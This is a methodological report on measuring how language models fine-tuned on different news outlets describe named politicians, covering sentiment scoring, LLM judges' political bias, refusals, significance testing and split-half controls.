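"Jane Doe is a very vocal critic of the corrupt former minister."

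A program that extracts every adjective finds "vocal", "corrupt" and "former". If the researcher then looks these up in a list of favourable and unfavourable words, "corrupt" counts against Doe, even though Doe is the one complaining about corruption.

A dependency parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on, avoids this mistake. It links "vocal" to "critic", and "Jane Doe" to "critic" as its subject. It links "corrupt" and "former" to "minister", who is someone else. The rule is to keep an adjective only if it is linked to the name or to a noun that the sentence equates with the name. This rule catches "Doe is stubborn", "Doe is a stubborn negotiator", "the stubborn Doe" and "Doe, a stubborn negotiator", and it keeps only "vocal" in the example.

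Counting adjectives misses a lot of description, even when each adjective is attached to the right person. In the opening example about Anthony Fauci, the telling words were "liar", "joke" and "hero", which are all nouns, so an adjective count would miss them. In "a true patriot", the adjective is "true", but the praise is in "patriot". It is better to extract the whole phrase and treat the adjectives as one part of it.

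Extracting the adjectives requires a separate rule for negation, because "not honest" and "hardly honest" both contain "honest". It also requires a rule for "lacks", because an adjective after "lacks" normally describes the missing thing. In "Doe lacks political courage", "political" describes the courage, not Doe. The 424 outputs with an adjective after "lacks" may therefore include few adjectives that describe a person.

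Parsers make mistakes on broken sentences, which outlet models often generate. Checking a hundred extractions per outlet by hand takes an afternoon and gives an error rate to report.

### The tone of the sentence and the view of the person

Whole-sentence sentiment runs into the same trouble as counting adjectives anywhere. Consider two more invented outputs:

| Output | Tone of the sentence | Sentiment towards Doe |
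|---|---|---|
| "Jane Doe is a very determined opponent of a brutal, corrupt regime." | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| "Jane Doe is a very bad loser who spoiled a wonderful evening for a much-loved charity." | Mixed, with several warm words | Unfavourable |

The words "brutal" and "corrupt" make the first output sound negative, but they describe the regime, and opposing such a regime is to Doe's credit. Target-level sentiment measures only how the sentence treats the named person. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) makes the same distinction for political messages. A strongly negative message can support a politician, and a neutral, factual one can report an opponent's defeat.

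Target-level scoring is difficult in news. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) introduced more than 3,000 hand-labelled news sentences and found that news mostly conveys sentiment indirectly, by describing what a person did and what came of it. "Doe closed three hospitals" has no evaluative adjective, and readers may disagree about how it makes her look. An outlet model trained on such sentences will generate similar ones.

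The NewsSentiment software library, which *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) used to study media bias, can do this. It takes as input the text before the name, the name, and the text after it. For most prefix prompts, the text before the name is empty. The study kept the neutral score in a separate column, which is good practice because it distinguishes a bland description from one that mixes praise and criticism.

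Many recent studies use a general language model for this instead. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) gave each person or concept in a news article a score between −1 and +1. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) instructed a model to list every politician and party in a speech, describe the passages that mention each one, and then judge the speaker's attitude to each. Results were significantly better on speeches in their original language than on machine translations, even for Hungarian. With a non-English newspaper, it is probably better to score the descriptions without translating them.

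A language model used as a judge can also be biased about politicians. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took 450 political sentences from news and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each one. They had seven models judge the sentiment towards the named person in six languages. Only the name and matching gender words changed, so the judgement should have stayed the same, but it changed for every model in every language. The models labelled left and centrist politicians more favourably than those on the right and far right, and the larger models had stronger biases.

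If an outlet model generates "Marine Le Pen is a very determined politician", such a judge may score the sentence lower because of the name. The same judge scores every outlet, so much of the error cancels when we compare two outlets on one person, but not when we compare two people. The simple remedy is to hide the name before scoring. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same sex, birth year and country, which made the labels much more consistent and slightly more accurate. Women's names still got more favourable labels than men's, and Russian and non-Western names did worse. Using one placeholder for everybody, such as "Person X", should remove this remaining bias too, though any "he" or "she" in the descriptions must also be replaced.

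The judge's instructions matter as much as the outlet model's prompt. On the English sentences, Llama 3 8B's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.38 with no worked examples in the prompt to 0.66 with six. Adding examples lowered Mistral 7B's score on the Arabic sentences from 0.38 to 0.24. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested judges on sentiment towards 30 topics and found that giving them a political persona lowered accuracy by 0.09 to 0.12 on average, whichever persona it was. So there's no reason to tell the judge which newspaper a description came from or to ask it to read as a conservative would. A researcher can choose between judges by hand-labelling a couple of hundred descriptions and seeing which judge comes closest to those labels.

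### Samples, temperature, paraphrases and names

To test whether bias results are brittle, *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) varied the metric, the scoring tool, the generation settings, the number of samples and the set of prompts. These five factors can also serve as a checklist for evaluating outlet models.

Ten outputs per outlet, person and prompt are too few to draw any conclusion about one person. If half of a model's descriptions of Doe are favourable, the standard error of the share in ten outputs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 16 percentage points. With 400 outputs it is 2.5 points. Small samples also often miss rarer words. The Republican model in the Fauci example gave "liar" a probability of 2.96%, and ten samples would contain no "liar" about 74% of the time.

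Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely words when it picks the next one. At temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose Outlet A's model gives "principled" a probability of 55% and "stubborn" 45%, and Outlet B's model has the figures reversed. At temperature 1, the software picks words in those proportions. At 0.5, the split widens to about 60% to 40%. At 0, it always picks the likelier word, so A's model always calls Doe principled and B's always calls her stubborn, which makes a small difference between the outlets look total. Temperature 1 is the right setting for estimating how often a model would use a word. Temperature 0 makes sense for the judge, where the researcher wants the single most probable label, and Elbouanani and colleagues used it there.

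Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable answers from a company-hosted model. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put the same questions to 12 models almost daily for four months. Answers fluctuated even at temperature 0 and without internet access, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The answers also changed abruptly on certain dates, one of which matched an update to GPT-4o. Running an open model locally at least avoids unannounced changes to the model.

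Testing several paraphrases of each prompt shows whether a finding depends on the wording. Choenni and colleagues used five templates per social group and took 200 words from each, so the number of distinct words could range from 200, if the templates agreed completely, to 1,000, if they had no words in common. They got 300 to 350 and concluded that the results were fairly robust to the template. However, their templates were close variants of "Why are [group] so ...", and the eight prompts in the table above differ much more. Srivatsa and Srinivasa used four prompts in 2023. A new study could perhaps cover both kinds of variation with five close paraphrases of "is a very" and two or three prompts that invite criticism. If Outlet A looks harsher than Outlet B under only one prompt, the finding applies only to that prompt.

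The form of the name can also matter. "President Doe" brings in what the model has learned about presidents, and one newspaper may write "Ms Doe" where another writes "Doe". The full name without a title is the safest default, and running the surname and the titled form as well shows how much difference they make. A full name can still be ambiguous. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports how models answered questions about political figures. Gemini replied that there were two famous people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an astronaut. Another model, Jamba, described a boxer when asked about Dmitry Pavlov. In a cloze test, the researcher would see only the adjective and could not tell that it described the boxer.

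### When the outlet model is a chat model

Chat models decline to judge a politician, or give both sides, much more often on some questions than on others. Cen and colleagues asked models "Which candidate is most [trait]?" about the US presidential candidates. For every trait, more than 40% of the weight in the answers went to "other" or "unsure", which they treat as a rough measure of refusal. In the remaining answers, the models linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate". Refusals were more common for "weak" and "incompetent" than for "popular" and "tenacious", so a table that left out refusals would under-represent some of the harshest words.

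In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tried several prompts before settling on "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. An open request like this gets far fewer refusals than asking directly for a moral evaluation, which models often refused to give. They had more success when they pasted the first answer into a new conversation, attributed it to "someone", and asked what that writer probably thought of the person. Noels and colleagues analysed 156,486 answers to the same open request and classed 3.3% as refusals. Another 8.8% didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary, so invention was a more common problem than refusal for this kind of prompt.

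Models refuse to answer about some people more often than others. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. If researchers drop refusals and average the rest, they lose more answers for some politicians than for others. They should report the refusal rate for each outlet and person alongside the sentiment score.

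Noels and colleagues distinguish refusals that the model generates itself from error messages and from canned replies, and attribute the latter two to filters outside the model. An outlet model run on the researcher's own machine normally has no such filters, so its refusals come from its training. A drop in refusals after fine-tuning on a newspaper is worth reporting even if the adjectives stay the same.

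Models can also leave things out without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues identified accusations or praise that at least 80% of the models mentioned, then checked which models omitted them. Models that wrote shorter answers tended to omit more, which is a good reason to ask every outlet model for answers of the same length.

Hedged answers are harder to score. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, Claude wrote that some people see Edward Snowden as a hero and others as a traitor, and then rated the text as neutral. The rating is fair, but it leaves out the two strong descriptions. Recording each description with the person or group it is attributed to keeps that information and shows whether fine-tuning has changed the balance between the descriptions or removed one.

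Current chat models show a political slant when they write freely about politicians. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) scored model-written text about 290 public figures and found more favourable sentiment towards those left of centre. Models deliberately given a political alignment wrote text that matched it, which suggests that free text can reveal the kind of shift an outlet model might show. Asking for a forecast of public opinion would measure something else, because the model would be estimating what voters think of a politician, not describing the politician. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), for example, nine models put Kamala Harris's favourability at about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls.

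For a base model, I/O permitting, word probabilities are the better main measure.

Some hosted services withhold word probabilities, but with an open model the researcher can read the probability of every word after "Jane Doe is a very". This removes sampling noise and picks up words too rare to appear in a few hundred outputs. The researcher can then use a fixed list of opposites to measure polarity without sentiment software. If "honest" has a probability of 2% and "dishonest" 0.5%, the score is ln(2/0.5), or 1.39. A negative score would mean that "dishonest" was more likely. When the vocabulary splits a word into pieces, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the pieces together.

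The list will miss any description that isn't on it, such as "a true patriot", so the researcher still needs a sample of free text. A chat model often starts its reply with a preamble such as "As", so the probability of "honest" as the first word is not meaningful. With an open chat model, the researcher can write the start of the reply ("Jane Doe is a very") and read the probabilities for the next word. This also avoids many refusals, but it measures what the model would write if it had already agreed to judge her, so the researcher should also report the free-text results and the refusal rate.

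## Comparing outlets and testing whether the difference is real

Srivatsa and Srinivasa printed descriptions from their four outlet models side by side. The first outlet's model described one politician as "an immature, perhaps naive, leader", while the second's described the same politician as "a true leader and a man to trust". The researchers consider it evident that the descriptions differ distinctly between outlets.

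They may be right, but these sentences can't show it, because the researchers picked them. The table contains 18 sentences, introduced as examples of the top descriptions, out of about 90,000 distinct sentences that the four models generated. Among that many, we would expect to find a compliment from one model and an insult from another. Even the fourth outlet's model alone described the same politician as "at loggerheads with the Party leadership" and as fit to be prime minister. The descriptions of another politician in the table hardly differ, with three outlets' models generating "a strong woman", "strong willpower" and "a strong regional leader".

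The examples are a good reason to run a test, and the test has to use all the outputs. The 2023 study doesn't compare its outlets this way, but the 2022 study published enough numbers for someone else to run the test.

### A test on seven outlets and ten people

Srivatsa and colleagues give the share of favourable outputs for each of ten people in each of seven outlet models. Each share comes from 80 outputs, ten for each of the eight prompts. They report no significance test, so the calculation below was made for this report.

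The first step is to turn the percentages back into counts. For example, 92.5% is 74 of 80 outputs. The 70 counts add up to 4,955 favourable outputs of 5,600, which matches the total in the study's separate table of prompts.

Each outlet has 800 outputs, and the favourable counts are 715, 713, 707, 707, 706, 705 and 702. If the outlet made no difference, we would expect about 707.9 for each, with a variance of 800 × 0.885 × 0.115 = 81.5. The chi-square statistic compares the actual spread with that variance:

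χ² = [(715 − 707.9)² + (713 − 707.9)² + ... + (702 − 707.9)²] / 81.5 = 124.9 / 81.5 = 1.5

Chance alone produces an average chi-square equal to the "degrees of freedom", which here is the number of outlets minus one, or 6. A result above 12.6 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The same method can test whether the ten people differ from one another, and whether the counts for any one person vary between outlets:

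| Comparison | Average from chance alone | Significant above | Chi-square | Adjusted for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the seven outlets | 6 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Between the ten people | 9 | 16.9 | 68 | 92 |
| Between outlets, for the same person | 60 | 79.1 | 39 | 53 |

The last column adjusts each chi-square because 39 is suspiciously low. The standard formula assumes that one cell of the table could by chance get more outputs from "lacks", the harshest prompt, than another. In this study every cell has exactly ten outputs from that prompt, so the results vary less by chance. The variance per output falls from 0.102 to 0.075, the average over the eight prompts, and dividing each chi-square by the ratio of the second figure to the first (0.74) corrects for this.

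After the correction, the variation between outlets is about what seven identical outlets would produce. The people do differ, mostly because two of them have favourable shares of about 82%. The other eight range from 87.5% to 91.6%, a spread that chance could explain. Since the two score low in almost every outlet's model, the cause could be coverage that the outlets have in common, or something GPT-2 had learned before it was trained on these articles.

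The study's one claim about outlets is that models trained on three of them produced more positive outputs about three people from the same political party. The counts are consistent with this, with 92.6% of outputs favourable in those three outlets' models and 90.4% in the other four. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, or about 1.9 after the adjustment for prompts, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

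But the threshold is valid only if the researchers chose the three outlets before looking at the results, and these are the three highest of the seven for those people. Even if all seven outlets were identical, the top three would average about 2.2 percentage points above the bottom four with samples of this size. The actual gap is 2.2 points, so the study offers no evidence that these outlets favour the party.

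The seven newspapers may still describe people differently. If one model called Doe "frugal" and another called him "principled", the polarity measure would count both as favourable. The published table also pools the prompts, so a difference that appeared only with "lacks" would be diluted by seven prompts that nearly always produce praise.

Irrelevant outputs further dilute any difference between outlets. The human evaluators judged only 36% of the outputs relevant to the person. If two outlets differ only in their relevant outputs, those outputs must differ by about 14 points to produce a 5-point difference overall. Still, the highest and lowest outlets are only 1.6 points apart in overall favourability, and these counts make a true gap of more than about 5 points between them unlikely.

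### How many descriptions a comparison needs

Suppose Outlet A's model describes Doe favourably 90% of the time and Outlet B's model 85% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs the following number of outputs from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Fixing the mix of prompts, as the 2022 study did, lowers the required sample size by roughly a quarter. With 80 outputs per model, the chance of detecting this difference is about 16%. A sample that small is enough to detect a larger difference, such as 90% against 73%.

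A study needs more outputs when it makes many comparisons. Seven outlets form 21 pairs, so covering ten people takes 210 comparisons. At the 5% level, about ten of them would look significant even if the outlets were identical. One person in the 2022 table has 77 favourable outputs from one outlet's model and 69 from another's. Tested alone, that gap has a p-value of about 0.025, so chance would produce one at least as large 2.5% of the time if the outlets were identical, but it is unremarkable as the widest gap among 210 comparisons. Dividing the 5% threshold by 210 is a strict way to allow for this, and it raises the number of outputs needed from 680 to about 1,800.

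Generating 1,800 short outputs per outlet and person takes little compute with an open model. Choosing a few people and pairs of outlets in advance still helps, because a short list of planned comparisons needs a much smaller correction for multiple testing.

### Comparing word by word

Comparing individual words can reveal differences that polarity misses, but the obvious ways of ranking the words work badly. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, common words such as "to" and "the" dominated the lists. Ranking by ratios instead favoured obscure words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

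Both failures come from ignoring how much a count can vary by chance. Monroe and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by its standard error. Suppose a word occurs *a* times among the *n*<sub>A</sub> descriptive words that Outlet A's model generated about Doe, and *b* times among Outlet B's *n*<sub>B</sub>. The difference in log-odds is

δ = ln[(*a* + α) / (*n*<sub>A</sub> + α₀ − *a* − α)] − ln[(*b* + α) / (*n*<sub>B</sub> + α₀ − *b* − α)]

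and its approximate z-score is

z = δ / √(1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α))

Here α is a small number of imaginary occurrences of the word added to each outlet's count, and α₀ is the total added across all words. Setting α in proportion to the word's frequency in all the outlets' outputs pulls the estimate towards "no difference" unless there are enough real occurrences to outweigh the imaginary ones. Adding α also avoids dividing by zero when one outlet's model never uses the word.

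In this invented example, each model has generated 3,000 descriptive words about Doe, and α₀ is 500:

| Word | Outlet A | Outlet B | α | Difference in count | Log-odds difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 150 | 120 | 20 | 30 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| stubborn | 40 | 15 | 2 | 25 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| quixotic | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.43 | 1.1 |

Raw counts would rank "popular" first, and log-odds would rank "quixotic" first. Only the z-score ranks "stubborn" first, the one word here with good evidence of a difference. The formula treats each occurrence as independent, but a model may repeat a word within an output, so it is safer to count each word once per output.

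Two models might use 400 different words about Doe between them. Testing each word at the 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. To limit these false alarms, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the log-odds tests in its comparison of model outputs. The procedure sorts the words by p-value, smallest first, and compares the p-value in position *k* with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/400. It keeps every word up to and including the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the words it keeps should be false alarms.

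The p-value for "stubborn" is about 0.0015. If the word ranked fifth, the limit would be 0.0006, and it would fail unless a later word passed. If it ranked 13th, the limit would be 0.0016, and it would pass. The rule is more lenient when many words show strong differences, because a long run of small p-values is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

A correction for multiple tests covers only the tests included in it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* corrects within each comparison but not across its nine subject areas, several models and several measures, so it treats patterns across subjects as descriptive. A study of ten outlets and twenty people would also have to choose between correcting across all its tests and treating the wider patterns as descriptive.

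These z-scores apply to words counted in generated text. If the researcher instead reads the probabilities directly from an open model, as the previous section recommends for base models, there is no sampling noise. Any two models will then differ on nearly every word, and the researcher can't use the formula to identify which differences matter and has to train more models to find out.

### Distances between outlets

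A single number for how differently two outlets treat a subject is sometimes more useful. Guo and colleagues computed such a number for ten US outlets, including Breitbart, CNN, Fox News and HuffPost, using 531,398 passages of news on five topics. For each cloze prompt, they merged the most probable words from every outlet's model into one list. They then gave each outlet a row of probabilities for those words, with a zero for any word not in that outlet's own top list. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two outlets' rows and averaged it over all prompts on a topic.

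The zeros can exaggerate a difference. Suppose two models give these probabilities after a prompt about Doe:

| Word | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| stubborn | 30% | 9% |
| honest | 10% | 20% |
| corrupt | 9% | 10% |

The distance between the two columns is 0.29. If the researcher keeps only each model's top two words, both 9% entries become zero and the distance rises to 0.72. Longer lists reduce this error, and looking up every word's actual probability in both models removes it.

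Guo and colleagues checked their distances against the judgement of five students who knew US politics and compared five of the outlets. The best version scored 0.53 on Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement. A simple comparison of word frequencies scored 0.33, so the language models matched the students' judgement better. But a BERT model trained to guess which outlet a passage came from scored 0.49, which is hardly worse given standard deviations of 0.08.

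Agreement was much lower (around 0.2) with survey data on which outlets Americans of each party read or trust. The survey and an expert rating of the outlets' politics agree at only about 0.5, so there is no firm standard to check against.

A large distance on prompts about Doe may have little to do with her. In their first paper, Guo and colleagues found that models trained on one topic worked almost as well on the others, which suggests that much of the distance reflects something general about an outlet, such as its politics or its house style. Running the same prompts with other people's names would show how much of the distance is specific to Doe.

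The amount of training text may also affect the result. On the Affordable Care Act, the Wall Street Journal's model was close to those of Fox News and Breitbart, although the Journal's audience is nearer the political centre. Guo and colleagues speculate that the Journal has moved right and its audience has not yet followed. However, the Journal had only 3,003 training passages on this topic, against 16,030 for CNN, and the Journal, Fox News and Breitbart were all among the four outlets with the least text. Their models may be similar partly because training changed them less from the base model.

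Spinde and colleagues trained one set of word vectors on about 101,000 HuffPost articles and another on about 81,000 Breitbart articles. They expected that, once the sets were aligned, the two vectors for a biased word would be further apart than those for a neutral word. The biased words they had chosen by hand were slightly closer than average, with a median similarity of 0.60 compared with 0.56 for the whole vocabulary, and they found no statistically significant support for their hypothesis.

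Of the 1,000 words that were furthest apart, 387 were names. A name's vector depends on the stories it appears in, so it can differ between two outlets because they cover different events in someone's life, even if they don't disagree about the person. Some names also belong to several people. Many names are rare, and rare words were often badly aligned. The method did find some striking differences, though the researchers say these were rare. For example, the neighbours of "nut" were foods in HuffPost but included "horrid" and "hater" in Breitbart.

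### Gaps between people within one model

If Doe scores lower with Outlet A's model than with Outlet B's, the reason may be that Outlet A writes more harshly about everybody. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Celine Wald and Lukas Pfahler avoid this problem by first comparing groups within each model, then comparing those gaps across models. They trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on text from six online communities and generated 13,300 outputs from each version. Their subjects were social groups, as in Choenni and colleagues' work on models trained on five news sources, but the method works equally well for named people.

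The table gives some of their average sentiment scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. WallStreetBets is a forum about trading shares, ChristianChat is a Christian forum and Ummah is a Muslim one.

| Model | Christians | Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, no further training | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| WallStreetBets | −0.059 | −0.066 | 0.007 |
| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 |

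The model trained on ChristianChat has the widest gap between its scores for Christians and Muslims. GPT-Neo already had a gap of 0.130, and subtracting that leaves 0.106 that appeared with the training. The WallStreetBets model has the most negative raw scores for Muslims, but its gap between the two religions is almost zero, and its average is below zero for nine of the 15 groups in the study, including Christians.

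A gap near zero can occur without equal treatment, because a model that ignores the name in the prompt will give everyone the same score. Wald and Pfahler report that nearly every output from the WallStreetBets model contained abuse or concerned banning a user from the forum. The gap is meaningful only if the outputs are about the right person. Wald and Pfahler also call a model biased whenever two averages are unequal, but averages from finite samples are almost never exactly equal, so a gap needs a standard error.

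If Doe is a politician, the average of many other people is a better comparison than one rival. Compared with the rival alone, Doe will appear to be disliked by any outlet that strongly favors the rival.

The 2022 study's claim about the party looks even weaker by this method. In the three outlets' models that supposedly favoured the party, 92.6% of outputs about its three members were favourable, compared with 87.3% for the other seven people, a gap of 5.3 points. The other four outlets' models also produced more favourable outputs about the three members, 90.4% compared with 87.2%, a gap of 3.2 points. The gaps differ by 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

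### Split halves and repeated runs

Suppose the distance between two outlet models on prompts about Doe is 0.27. To interpret that number, we need to know how far apart two models of the same newspaper would be. Even those two would differ, partly because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, determines the order of the training articles and, if the model uses an adapter, some of the adapter's starting values. The articles are also only a sample of what the newspaper might have published about Doe.

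Several studies have measured how much the seed affects results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models with five different seeds on standard language tests. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.83). The study found no seed that was reliably better than the others, including 42, which many programmers believe works best. Guo and colleagues used 42 for all their models, so we can't tell from their results how much the distances would change with a different seed.

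Measures of bias also vary with the random seed. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared models whose original training differed only in the seed, and their gender-bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60. Outlet models should vary less than this because they all start from the same base model. Part of the instability came from dividing by a baseline probability estimated from a single sentence template. The typicality score also divides by a baseline, which is another reason to average the "no name" probability over many prompts or names.

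Repeating the training with different random seeds helps test whether a difference between outlets is real. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation in bias scores across three seeds, but the averages showed a reliable pattern. Smaller effects need more repetition, and the effect may be small when both outlets are mainstream newspapers.

Changing the seed while keeping the same articles captures only the randomness of training. A split-half control also captures the luck of which articles are in the collection. The researcher divides Outlet A's articles into two random halves, trains a model on each with a different seed, and measures the distance between the two models exactly as for two outlets. Outlet B gets the same treatment. Here are some invented results:

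| Models compared | Distance on prompts about Doe |
|---|---|
| Two halves of Outlet A | 0.20 |
| Two halves of Outlet B | 0.24 |
| One half of A with one half of B (average of four pairs) | 0.27 |

Models trained on different outlets are 0.27 apart, while models trained on the same outlet are 0.22 apart on average. The difference between outlets therefore adds only about 0.05, and with so few models, even that could be chance. Both comparisons have to use models trained on half of an outlet's collection. Training on the full collection doubles the amount of text, so the resulting distances aren't comparable with those between half-size models.

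Newspapers often run several articles about one event. If both halves include articles about the same event, they will be more alike than two independent samples of the paper's coverage, and the control will understate the noise. Assigning whole weeks to one half or the other reduces this problem.

Neither the Guo study nor the word-vector study reports a comparison between two halves of the same outlet's articles. This makes Spinde and colleagues' median similarity of 0.56 hard to interpret, because two halves of HuffPost might have been only slightly more similar.

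A formal test needs more than two models per outlet. A permutation test is one simple option. The researcher calculates how much larger the distances are between models from different outlets than between models from the same outlet, then repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the same models into two equal groups. If the outlets really differ, the true division should give one of the largest values. With three models per outlet there are ten divisions, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. Four models per outlet give 35 divisions and a minimum p-value of 0.029, and five give 126 divisions and a minimum of 0.008.

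Each outlet therefore needs at least four models for a result at the 5% level. The researcher can split each outlet's articles into four parts and train one model on each, but a person named in 500 sentences will then appear in only about 125 per model. For people with little coverage, it may be better to train on overlapping random samples and treat the result as a rough guide.

Thousands of outputs from one model can't replace these extra models. The outputs measure that one model very precisely, but if its training run happened to make "stubborn" more likely, they all reflect the same accident. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, which correlates two measures of bias across many fine-tuned models. When they counted each social group in each model as a separate observation,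 they found a significant relationship in 15 of 18 settings. When they resampled whole models instead, the relationship held up in 14 of the 18. Cen and colleagues likewise warn that repeated answers from the same model can be highly correlated, or even identical, which makes error bars too small.

The control also has to use the same measure as the main result. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, found that measures of how much training runs vary don't always agree, and tend to disagree more when the models are fairly stable. Models trained on two halves of a newspaper could give the same share of favourable descriptions but use quite different adjectives, so a study that reports both the share and the adjectives needs to run the control on each.

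Another useful check is to compare the outlets on a subject they have no reason to cover differently. Monroe and colleagues applied one of their methods to senators' speeches congratulating home-state sports teams and found almost no partisan words. For outlet models, researchers might use prompts about a retired athlete whom the newspapers cover in much the same way. If the measured difference is as large for the athlete as for Doe, the difference for Doe probably isn't political.

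## Checking that a description comes from the outlet's articles

Split halves and repeated runs can show that two outlet models describe Jane Doe differently, but not that a particular description has any support in the newspaper. The word "stubborn" may come from the base model's original training, or the model may have produced a fluent sentence that matches nothing anybody has published. Srivatsa and Srinivasa therefore searched the outlet's articles for the closest match to each generated sentence.

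They used software that computes vectors for whole sentences, much as word vectors represent single words. For each generated sentence, they found the corpus sentence with the closest vector, as measured by cosine similarity. They then checked whether the similarity was at least 0.6 and whether both sentences concerned the same person, which gives four outcomes:

| | Nearest sentence concerns the same person | Nearest sentence concerns someone else |
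|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.6 or more | True positive | False positive |
| Similarity below 0.6 | False negative | True negative |

A true positive counts as a successful description. Precision is the share of close matches that concern the right person. Recall is the share of right-person matches that reach 0.6. The F1 score combines the two, and in terms of the table it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

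The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, which are generated sentences that resemble nothing in the newspaper and whose nearest match concerns somebody else. These are arguably the worst sentences an outlet model can generate. If 1,000 generated sentences included 300 true positives, 40 false positives, 20 false negatives and 640 true negatives, F1 would be 0.91, although nearly two-thirds of the sentences would have no support in the newspaper. The study doesn't report the number of true negatives.

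The two best prompts were "is described as having characteristics" and "is described as being". Across the four outlets, their F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 against the articles, and from 0.50 to 0.82 against the "is described as" sentences that the researchers had constructed for the second round of training. Both the 0.79 and the 0.82 come from one prompt at one outlet, which yielded only 177 distinct sentences. Without that case, the ranges are 0.86 to 0.95 and 0.50 to 0.74. The figures for the first outlet's constructed sentences are inconsistent, since a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.97 would give an F1 of 0.58 rather than the reported 0.50.

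### What a shared name does to the score

Srivatsa and Srinivasa left people's names in the articles but masked them in the constructed sentences, which they say produced more relevant matches. A crude similarity measure that only counts shared words shows why names matter. Suppose the model generates "Jane Doe is stubborn" and the corpus contains two sentences:

| Corpus sentence | Similarity with names left in | Similarity with each full name replaced by "X" |
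|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe is unwell | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| John Roe is stubborn | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the names left in, the nearest sentence is the one about Doe's health. It scores above 0.6 and concerns the right person, so "stubborn" counts as a true positive. Replacing the names makes a sentence about Roe the nearest, and "stubborn" becomes a false positive. The effect should be weaker in the study, because its software captures meaning as well as wording. But a shared name still tends to raise the similarity, and makes the nearest sentence more likely to concern the right person.

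The drop from one set of scores to the other doesn't measure this effect alone, because the two collections differ in other ways. There are fewer constructed sentences, they cover fewer people, and each contains only one clause. They also begin with the same "is described as" wording as the prompts, which should raise the similarities.

In the masked test, with "is described as being" at the second outlet, 52% of close matches concerned the right person, compared with 84% in the articles. Random matching would rarely find the right person, because a typical person accounts for only about 1% of the constructed sentences. The model had therefore clearly linked the ten test people with facts about them, though some of those links could come from GPT-2's original training.

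Scoring the same article sentences twice, once with names and once with placeholders, would isolate the effect of the name. A stricter control is to replace Roe's name with Doe's in the descriptions generated for Roe and run the check again. If the altered descriptions pass nearly as often as Doe's own, the check is mostly detecting the name.

### Whether the description fits this outlet

The 2023 check compares each model's descriptions only with its own outlet's text. A description like "a strong leader" closely matches text about the same politician in almost any newspaper, so Outlet A's model could pass with descriptions that fit Outlet B's articles just as well. The check tests whether a description suits the person, but a study of media slant must also test whether it fits the outlet's articles better than those of its competitors.

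To find out, a researcher can compare every model's descriptions with every outlet's articles. Here are some invented average similarities for descriptions of Doe:

| | Outlet A's articles | Outlet B's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet A model's descriptions | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Outlet B model's descriptions | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Outlet B's articles give closer matches to everything, perhaps because they contain more sentences about Doe, so Outlet A's model seems to fit them slightly better than its own outlet's articles. Comparing total similarity across pairings accounts for this. The total is 0.66 + 0.65 = 1.31 when each model is paired with its own outlet's articles and 0.67 + 0.60 = 1.27 when the pairs are swapped, so the true pairing is ahead by 0.04. With four outlets, there are 24 ways to pair models with article collections. If the true pairing has the highest total similarity, the p-value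 is 1/24, or about 0.04.

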